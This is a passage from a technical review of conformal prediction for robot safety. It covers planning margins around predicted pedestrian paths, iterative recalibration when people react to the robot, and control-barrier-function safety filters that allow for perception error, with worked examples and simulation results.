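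*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments Using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) adds conformal regions to such a planner. In the version that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues summarise, a model predicts a pedestrian's path, and the score for each recorded run is the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any time. A tube of radius r, the threshold, around the predicted path contains the whole actual path with probability at least 1 − α. If the robot must stay 0.8 metres from people and r is 0.5 metres, the planner keeps the robot at least 1.3 metres from every predicted position. By the triangle inequality, the robot then stays at least 0.8 metres from the real person whenever the tube contains that person's actual path.

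The safety guarantee applies only when the planner can find a path that keeps this distance. In a narrow aisle with two pedestrians, the tubes may block every path. The robot then needs a fallback, such as stopping, and that fallback must be known to be safe there.

The method also assumes that the observed positions of people are correct. To account for perception errors, engineers could enlarge the tube by a perception margin and add the two miscoverage rates. However, the margin from Dixit and colleagues, which holds from every viewpoint, applies only to static obstacles.

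*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2023) replaces the fixed threshold with one updated by adaptive conformal inference. The tubes widen when predictions get worse, whatever the reason, but coverage is guaranteed only on average over the long run.

### When people react to the margin

A fixed tube doesn't account for distribution shift caused by the robot's interaction with people. If a wider tube makes the robot keep further away, people may walk differently, and the recorded errors would then no longer apply to them.

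Dixit and colleagues dealt with the shift in their problem by preparing for every position. The equivalent here would be a tube that holds for every policy the robot might follow, which would usually be very wide. Two groups have instead proposed starting from an initial choice and recalibrating repeatedly.

Binny runs the robot with the current margins, records how the other agents move, recalibrates and repeats. Each new margin is a weighted average of the old margin and the newly calibrated one, to prevent large jumps. The process stops when the margins hardly change between rounds.

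Whether the process settles depends on how much the calibrated margin changes when people's paths change, and how much their paths change when the margin does. If the product of these two sensitivities is 0.5, a 40-centimetre change in the margin is followed by a change of at most 20 centimetres in the next round, then 10, then 5. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the process converges to a single distribution of behaviour, and a margin calibrated for it, whenever the product is below 1.

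Binny argues that the first sensitivity is at most 1 under mild assumptions. This holds if no error moves by more than a given distance, but the theorem measures the *average* movement. If 5% of the errors move by 20 centimetres and the rest stay the same, the average movement is 1 centimetre, but the threshold may rise by 20 centimetres. Convergence therefore needs a stronger assumption than Binny suggests.

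Binny tested the method on simulated vehicles crossing a circle. With two vehicles, only one used margins and the limit on misses was 15%. With three, all used margins and the limit was 10%. A run succeeded if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

| Vehicles and method | Collisions | Predictions outside the region | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, no margins | 43.0% | – | 57.0% |
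| Two, calibrated once | 0.0% | 0.3% | 90.5% |
| Two, recalibrated repeatedly | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% |
| Two, predictor also retrained | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% |
| Three, no margins | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| Three, calibrated once | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Three, recalibrated repeatedly | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Three, predictor also retrained | 0.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

A single calibration gave margins that were much too wide with two vehicles and much too narrow with three, so engineers cannot correct for reactions simply by adding a little space. With two vehicles, the margins were sometimes so wide that neither could proceed.

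The repeated version narrowly missed its target with three vehicles. Its regions are meant to hold throughout at least 90% of runs, so well under 10% of individual predictions should fall outside them, but 11.0% did. Binny also reports that the margins started changing again when the process continued past its stopping point, so a small change between two rounds does not prove that the process has settled.

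A more practical objection is that the safety guarantee applies only once the margins have converged, and the first round uses no margins. In the simulation, the first-round policy collided in 43% of runs, which would be unacceptable around real people.

### A guarantee at every update

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead start with a tube so wide that it is safe whatever the robot does, then shrink it. They want each new policy to be safe *before* the robot tries it, which requires a limit on how much people can respond to the change in policy.

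Suppose the robot has just completed a batch of runs with radius r, and calibration on those runs gives a threshold q. The engineers want a new radius r′. Changing the radius changes the robot's actions, and changing the actions can move people's paths. Let κ be an upper bound on the combined effect, so that people's paths move by at most κ metres for each metre of change in the radius. The prediction error can then grow by at most κ|r′ − r|, so the new tube is wide enough if

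r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

The smallest solution for κ < 1 is

r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r, and r′ = (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q > r.

For example, let the first radius be 2 metres, q = 0.8 metres and κ = 0.2. The new radius is (0.8 + 0.4)/1.2 = 1 metre. The extra 20 centimetres above q cover changes in how people move when the robot comes a metre closer. If q then falls by 1 centimetre for every 10 centimetres the radius shrinks, the next two radii are 0.75 and 0.69 metres, and the radius settles at 0.67 metres. There q equals the radius, so the tube is exactly as wide as it needs to be for people walking near a robot that uses it.

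Convergence needs a smaller κ than safety does. If e is the distance between the current radius and the final one, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues show that the next distance is at most

2κe/(1 − κ) + (calibration error)/(1 − κ).

In the factor 2κ/(1 − κ), one κ in the numerator comes from people's response and the other from the old radius in the update formula. The factor is below 1 only if κ < 1/3. At κ = 0.2 it is 0.5, so the radius's distance from its final value at least halves in each round, apart from the calibration error. If that error never exceeds C, the radius ends up within C/(1 − 3κ) of its final value, or 2.5C for κ = 0.2. A κ between 1/3 and 1 still gives a safe radius each time, but the radii are no longer guaranteed to settle.

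In a simulation with α = 0.1, a car passed a pedestrian who moved away as the car came near. The model that predicted the pedestrian's path ignored this reaction. Each round had 1,000 runs. With the update formula, the radius shrank to about 0.78 metres and coverage stayed at its target throughout. A radius of about 0.54 metres, computed from data on pedestrians who did not react, covered almost none of the actual paths. Setting each new radius to q, without the extra term, brought coverage close to zero in the early rounds, but it recovered once the radius stopped changing. The extra term therefore matters most while the policy is still changing.

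A second simulation, with one drone flying among five others, is less convincing. Every method tested, including fixed margins, avoided all collisions because the other drones had learned to keep clear. The radius fell from 8 metres to 3.82 after one round and 1.02 after five. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues used κ = 0.6, which is too large for their convergence theorem to apply. They also computed a separate 90% threshold for each of the five drones and used the largest. As with separately calibrated keypoints, the joint guarantee is weaker, only 50% for all five drones together, though measured coverage stayed above 90%.

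Confidence that all the updates are safe also falls with each round. Each update may fail with probability 0.05, because an unlucky batch can give too small a q. Over 20 rounds these probabilities can add up to 1, which leaves no guarantee that *every* update was safe. Engineers who plan many rounds should allow a smaller failure probability in each, which needs more runs or a slightly wider tube.

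### How could anyone know how people will respond?

The whole scheme depends on κ. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues split κ into the planner's sensitivity to the radius, which engineers can compute or measure, and people's sensitivity to the robot's actions, which is harder to determine.

They give a formula for the second part, based on how strongly a person's next position can depend on their current position and on the robot. These effects multiply at each step, so the bound grows exponentially with the length of the plan, and they say it can be far too cautious. In their car simulation, if the car and pedestrian always stay at least 0.8 metres apart, the formula allows the pedestrian's path to move by about 190 metres for each metre per second of change in the car's velocity. The path could move by at most 10 metres, because the run lasts 5 seconds and the car can push the pedestrian at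 no more than 1 metre per second.

They suggest measuring the response instead. Engineers try a range of radii, record how far people's paths move from one radius to the next, and use the largest change per unit of radius as the estimate. Under suitable assumptions about the data, this estimate is an upper bound with a known confidence. The chance that it is wrong adds to the failure probability of the update.

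In simulation this is easy, because engineers can replay the same pedestrian with the same intentions against two policies. They can't do that with a real person, who meets the robot once and may behave differently the next time for unrelated reasons. But the update formula also works with a weaker bound, which only requires that the true 90% quantile of the errors change by at most κ metres per metre of radius. Engineers can estimate that quantile from a different group of pedestrians at each radius. These estimates come only from radii they have already tried, so the bound may not hold at the next one. The most defensible approach seems to be to reduce the radius in small steps and return to the last safe radius if the errors grow faster than κ allows.

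The bound is easier to justify when the other agents are robots from the same team, since the engineers wrote their software. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) applies the same idea to mixed teams, such as ground robots working with drones. Each class of robot has its own margin. Changing the drones' margin can also alter the ground robots' errors, so the update for each class accounts for changes in all the margins. If no set of margins satisfies every condition, the team returns to its cautious starting margins.

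Robots on one mission share information and react to each other, so their errors are not independent. Cherenson and Panagou therefore treat each mission as one calibration example. If five robots track a target and one of them may fail, the mission's score is the fourth smallest of their five errors. At α = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the method needs at least 29 missions, however many robots take part in each.

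## How do safety filters use conformal error bounds?

The planners in the previous section account for the margin when they choose a whole route. A safety filter instead checks each action that another controller proposes, and changes it only if the action could lead to an unsafe state. The controller can be a learned policy with no guarantee of its own, so engineers can add a filter to an existing robot without redesigning its planner.

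### Control barrier functions

Many filters use a control barrier function, a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant that the engineers choose. Far from danger, h is large and may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, so does the permitted rate of fall, and a robot that starts with h ≥ 0 therefore stays there. Among the actions that satisfy the constraint, the filter picks the one closest to the proposed action. For most robots dh/dt is linear in the action, which makes this a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve many times a second.

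Suppose the warehouse robot is approaching a shelf at speed v from a distance d, and can brake at up to 1 metre per second squared. It needs v²/2 metres to stop, so a suitable barrier function is h = d − v²/2, the distance that would remain if it braked fully now. If u is its acceleration (negative for braking), then dh/dt = −v(1 + u). With γ = 1 per second, the constraint becomes

u ≤ h/v − 1.

At 1.5 metres per second and 3.2 metres from the shelf, h is 2.075 and the limit on u is 0.38, so the robot may still speed up. At the same speed and 1.2 metres from the shelf, h is 0.075 and the robot must brake at 0.95 or harder. Full braking makes dh/dt zero, so the robot always has an admissible action while h ≥ 0.

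### A filter with the wrong distance

This works only if the robot knows its state. Suppose the true distance is 1.2 metres but the camera's estimate is 1.5. The filter then computes h as 0.375 instead of 0.075, and allows the robot to brake at as little as 0.75. If the error stays at 30 centimetres and the controller brakes no harder than the filter requires, the true h falls below zero after 0.22 seconds. From then on, even full braking cannot prevent a collision, but the filter computes h as 0.3. Suganda and Hu (2026), in *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, call this a false certification of safety, and point out that even a moderate error can cause one near the edge of the safe set.

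A conformal threshold can supply the missing margin. Let x be the true state, x̂ the estimate and r a bound on the distance between them. Suppose h has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that moving the state by some distance changes h by at most L times that distance. Then

h(x) ≥ h(x̂) − L · ‖x − x̂‖ ≥ h(x̂) − L · r.

If the filter requires h(x̂) ≥ L · r, the true state is safe at that moment whenever the error is at most r. When r is a conformal threshold, the error is at most r with probability at least 1 − α.

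In the braking example, h changes by one metre for each metre of distance, so L = 1 if the robot's speed is known exactly. With the 12-centimetre threshold, the filter uses h − 0.12 in place of h. At 1.5 metres per second, it requires full braking at an estimated distance of 1.245 metres instead of 1.125. An uncertain speed would require a larger margin, because an error of just 0.1 metres per second changes the stopping distance by about 15 centimetres, which is more than the margin for distance.

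The constant L can make the margin larger than necessary, because using it means treating every error as if it pointed in the most harmful direction. Engineers could instead calibrate h itself, using h(x̂) − h(x) as the score. The filter then doesn't need L, and an error that makes the shelf seem closer than it is has a negative score. Zhao and colleagues used a one-sided score of this kind for the rules their robot arm had to follow.

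### When the margin leaves no action

A larger margin r protects the robot only while some available action satisfies the filter's constraint. The braking constraint with this margin is u ≤ (h(x̂) − r)/v − 1, and the brakes cannot make u lower than −1. An admissible action therefore exists only if the estimated distance is at least v²/2 + r.

Suppose the robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second and estimates that the shelf is 1.4 metres away. With r = 12 centimetres, it must brake at 0.90 metres per second squared or harder, which it can do. If it then enters a dark aisle and r jumps to 40 centimetres, the constraint requires braking at 1.08, which is more than its brakes can deliver. The robot could hit the shelf, because the true distance could be as little as 1 metre and it needs 1.125 metres to stop. At 1.4 metres per second, it would just have had enough room. Engineers can avoid the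 problem by slowing the robot down before r grows, or by using the largest r it may need from the start.

If the error bound r is infinite, the filter has no admissible action at any speed. Adaptive conformal inference can make r infinite after a few misses, and so can a total-variation radius of α or more. A robot that uses either method needs a separate fallback, such as stopping, that is still safe when the filter fails.

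In a corridor 1.5 metres wide, the robot's estimated position must be at least the error bound r from each wall. If r exceeds 75 centimetres, no position meets this requirement, even for a robot with no width.

### Measurement-robust barrier functions

In the braking example, dh/dt depends only on the speed and the braking, and the robot knows both, so subtracting r from h is enough to enforce the original constraint at the true state. More often, the effect of an action on h also depends on the part of the state that the robot can't measure exactly. For example, when a robot passes a pillar, turning left raises h if the pillar is on the right and lowers it if the pillar is on the left.

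Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, introduced a constraint for this case. Write c(x, u) for dh/dt + γh in state x under action u, so that safety requires c(x, u) ≥ 0. A state error of at most r changes c by at most r(A + B‖u‖). Here B is a Lipschitz constant for the action's effect on h, and A is one for everything else in c. The filter therefore requires

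c(x̂, u) ≥ r(A + B‖u‖).

The ‖u‖ term tightens the constraint more for stronger actions, because their effects are less certain. When r is zero, the constraint reduces to the ordinary one.

The same constants determine how large r can be. An admissible action exists if r is below c(x̂, 0)/A, meaning the robot is safe enough when it does nothing. One also exists if r is below the strength of the action's effect on h divided by B, because the controls can then outweigh the uncertainty about their effect. Both formulas assume the action can be arbitrarily large, so a robot with weak brakes tolerates less error than the formulas give. Dean and colleagues also use the formulas to decide where to collect training images, taking more from states where the tolerable error is small.

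The robust filter was tested on a simulated Segway that had to keep its pitch angle within limits. With a constant error of 0.2 in the angle, an ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set and the robust one did not. The same happened when a model trained on 800 labelled images estimated the Segway's position and angle from a camera. The largest error in the robust filter's run was 0.201, just above the assumed bound of 0.2, but the Segway stayed safe. The bound was a worst-case assumption rather than a conformal threshold, and each comparison shows a single run per filter.

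In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) classify filters that check the constraint at the estimated state and add a margin as point-based. They argue that these filters tend to allow collisions as the error grows. Set-based filters look for one action that is safe for every state within the error bound. If the obstacle could be slightly to the left or right, no single turn is safe in both cases, and the robot may stall in front of it.

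They compromise by taking the worst case only for the part of the constraint that does not depend on the action. They then train a neural network to predict the resulting margin from the estimate and the error bound, and fine-tune it in simulated runs to shrink the margin where possible. The table shows their results for 1,000 simulated quadrotor flights past an obstacle, at the higher of two reported error levels.

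| Filter | Collisions | Too slow to reach goal | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Point-based, strong fixed margin | 3.8% | 0% | 0.59 ms |
| Point-based, adaptive margin | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 ms |
| Set-based | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Compromise, worst case computed | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Compromise, margin learned | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

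The comparison did not include the filter from Dean and colleagues. The learned margin has no formal guarantee, because the network may predict too small a value for states unlike those in its training data.

Rober and colleagues also ran the learned version on a real four-legged robot, which walked past two obstacles using only its own estimate of its position. This estimate understated the distance travelled by up to 18%, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. The robot collided in three of ten trials with an ordinary filter and in none of ten with the learned one. If the two filters were equally safe, chance would produce such a split about one time in ten. The researchers had set the error bound in advance to cover both errors, so the trials did not test drift beyond the bound. Conformal calibration on recorded walks could supply a bound with a known miscoverage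 rate.

### From one frame to a whole run

These filters keep the robot safe throughout a run if the error stays within r at every moment. A threshold calibrated on single frames at α = 0.05 covers each frame with probability 95%. Over 100 frames, or ten seconds at 10 frames per second, the union bound gives a lower bound of 1 − 100 × 0.05 = −4 on the probability that all the errors stay within r, which is no useful guarantee. All 100 errors would stay within r in 0.6% of runs if they were independent, and in 95% if they always exceeded r together.

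A miss does not necessarily cause a collision, because the error may make the robot too cautious or occur far from any obstacle. A filtered robot is therefore usually much safer than these figures imply, but the per-frame guarantee does not establish how much safer.

Engineers can divide α among the frames, as with the sides of a box. For a 95% probability that the bounds hold on all 100 frames of a sequence, each frame needs α = 0.0005, which requires at least 1,999 calibration examples. An eight-hour shift at 10 frames per second has 288,000 frames and would require almost 5.8 million examples.

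Calibrating on whole runs, with the worst error in each run as its score, is usually better. For a 95% guarantee, 19 runs are enough for a finite threshold, however similar the frames within a run are. The margin is larger than a per-frame margin because it must cover the worst moment of a run, and the guarantee applies only to runs no longer than those in the calibration set. The runs must also be exchangeable, and they again won't be if a new margin changes how the robot drives. One remedy is to calibrate over every position, as Dixit and colleagues did. Another is to update the policy repeatedly, which *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) does for controllers based on barrier functions.

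A robot using adaptive conformal inference could stay within its long-run limit on misses even if its perception error exceeds the bound once in every run, just as it reaches a shelf.

### A simulated car in a corridor

Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, use a conformal threshold in a measurement-robust filter. They calibrate at a grid of states instead of along a route. At each grid point, a simulator generates noisy sensor readings, and the usual conformal procedure gives a threshold. The error bound r is the largest of these thresholds plus an allowance for the states between grid points, which depends on how quickly the sensor reading and the network's estimate can change with the state. The bound then holds with probability at least 1 − α at every state in the workspace, even if the policy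 takes the car along a new route, but a change in the sensor noise would invalidate it.

The filter keeps each action until the car could have moved far enough to use up its spare margin. If the barrier function allows for a total error of Δ and the top speed is F, the next update comes after

(Δ − r)/F

seconds. A larger Δ means fewer updates but a more restrictive constraint.

Yang and colleagues tested the robust filter on a simulated model car in a corridor 1.5 metres wide with a corner. A neural network estimated the car's position and heading from 64 laser beams with random noise. With α = 0.25, calibration gave r = 0.34, and they set Δ to 0.35. In 100 runs of 30 seconds, the car stayed safe in 93% with the robust filter and in 16% with an ordinary filter that did not account for errors in the estimates.

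The guaranteed probability of safety is far below 93%. It is at least 75% until the next update and at least 0.75ᵐ over m updates, which is below 6% after ten. With a spare margin of 0.01 and a top speed of about 1.4 metres per second, an update comes roughly every 7 milliseconds, or more than 4,000 times in 30 seconds, so the guarantee for a whole run is practically zero. Raising it to 90% would take about 40,000 calibration readings at every grid point, but the researchers had only 12,500 in total. The 0.75ᵐ bound also assumes that an error at one update doesn't make an error at the next more likely.

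The 93% is still good evidence that the margin helps when the noise is the same as in calibration. During the runs, 75% of the errors were below 0.32, so the bound of 0.34 was valid and only slightly cautious. Yang and colleagues did not test the filter under distribution shift.

### Larger margins near the edge of the view

A single bound for all states can be too small where perception is hardest and needlessly large elsewhere. Suganda and Hu studied a robot that follows a leader and must keep the leader in its camera's view, between 0.3 and 3 metres away and within about 44 degrees of the camera's axis. The network's errors grow towards the edge of the image, where h is also smallest and an error does most harm.

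Suganda and Hu therefore divide the states into three zones by the estimated value of h, and calibrate each zone on 450 recorded runs. A run's score in a zone is its largest error in that zone. The miscoverage rates are 0.01 near the edge of the view, 0.10 in the middle zone and 0.45 well inside, where even a large error seldom takes the leader out of view. The margin changes gradually between zones so that the filter's commands don't jump.

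They ran 100 simulated trials with each of four versions:

| Margin | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Inner-zone margin everywhere | 23% |
| Edge-zone margin everywhere | 73% |
| Separate margin for each zone | 95% |

The edge-zone margin has the strictest miscoverage rate, yet more than a quarter of its trials failed. The margin was so large that the filter often found no admissible action, even in easy positions. A low miscoverage rate therefore doesn't make a robot reliable if the margin excludes the actions the robot needs.

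The guarantee for the zone-based version is only 1 − (0.01 + 0.10 + 0.45), or 44%. Suganda and Hu attribute the gap between this and the observed 95% mainly to harmless misses in the inner zone. Even the 44% relies on two doubtful assumptions. The proof assumes that the estimate moves smoothly according to the robot's motion model, but a camera-based estimate can jump from one frame to the next and push the tightened h below zero. It also assumes that the calibration runs and the new runs use the same controller, but the final controller contains margins computed from the calibration runs. All the trials used the same simulated race track, and none tested a distribution shift.

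According to Suganda and Hu, *Conformal Prediction in the Loop* (Zhang, Hoxha and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal bounds on a learned state estimator's error in a risk-aware barrier function, and obtains safety guarantees from a finite calibration set for systems with random disturbances.

### Learned filters that adapt while the robot works

Engineers may be unable to write down h for a robot that sees only camera images. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses a network that learns a safety value from recorded runs. The value estimates how far the robot will stay from failure if it acts as safely as it can from now on. The network also predicts the value that would follow from a proposed action. If this predicted value is too low, the filter switches to a learned backup policy that tries to maximise safety.

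A fixed switching level is unreliable when the network is wrong, so Huriot and colleagues adjust it with adaptive conformal inference. After each step, the network recomputes the value from the new image, and the score is the amount by which the earlier prediction was too optimistic. Misses raise the level that a proposed action must reach, and enough misses trigger a switch to the backup policy.

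The guarantee limits to α the long-run fraction of all steps on which the filter accepts a proposed action and the safety value then falls below its limit. It does not cover steps under the backup policy, so the value can also fall below its limit there. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. It applies to the *learned* value, so if the network fails to detect an obstacle in both the old image and the new one, the two values agree and the filter records no miss.

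In the first simulated test of the filter under distribution shift, a car had to get past two obstacles to reach a goal. Training used a constant speed and exact steering, and the tests added random changes to one or both. The table shows the average number of steps, out of about 605 per run, on which the learned value was below its limit.

| Conditions | No filter | Fixed level | Adaptive level |
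|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

The adaptive filter did better in every case, and used the backup policy on 22 to 26 steps per run, compared with 10 to 18. But with α set to 0.2, the guarantee would allow accepted actions alone to cause about 120 low-value steps per run, so it explains very little of this result.

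In the second simulation, the shift was closed-loop because the filter took the car into states that were rare in the network's training data, which came from runs of the unfiltered policy. Over 1,000 steps, the learned value was below its limit on 287 steps without a filter, 140 with a fixed level and 20 with an adaptive level at α = 0.1. Both filters also reduced the number of goals the car reached, from 5.9 per run to 1.2 with the fixed level and 0.8 with the adaptive one, and the car spent more than 40% of its time under the backup policy.

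These counts come from the learned value, so they would leave out any danger the network did not detect. The backup policy has no guarantee either, and the filter relies on it most when the network's predictions have been wrong.

*Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) also combines online updates with barrier functions, but it addresses unknown noise in the robot's motion. A robot whose position estimate is also uncertain would need one margin for its current position and another for where its next action will take it.
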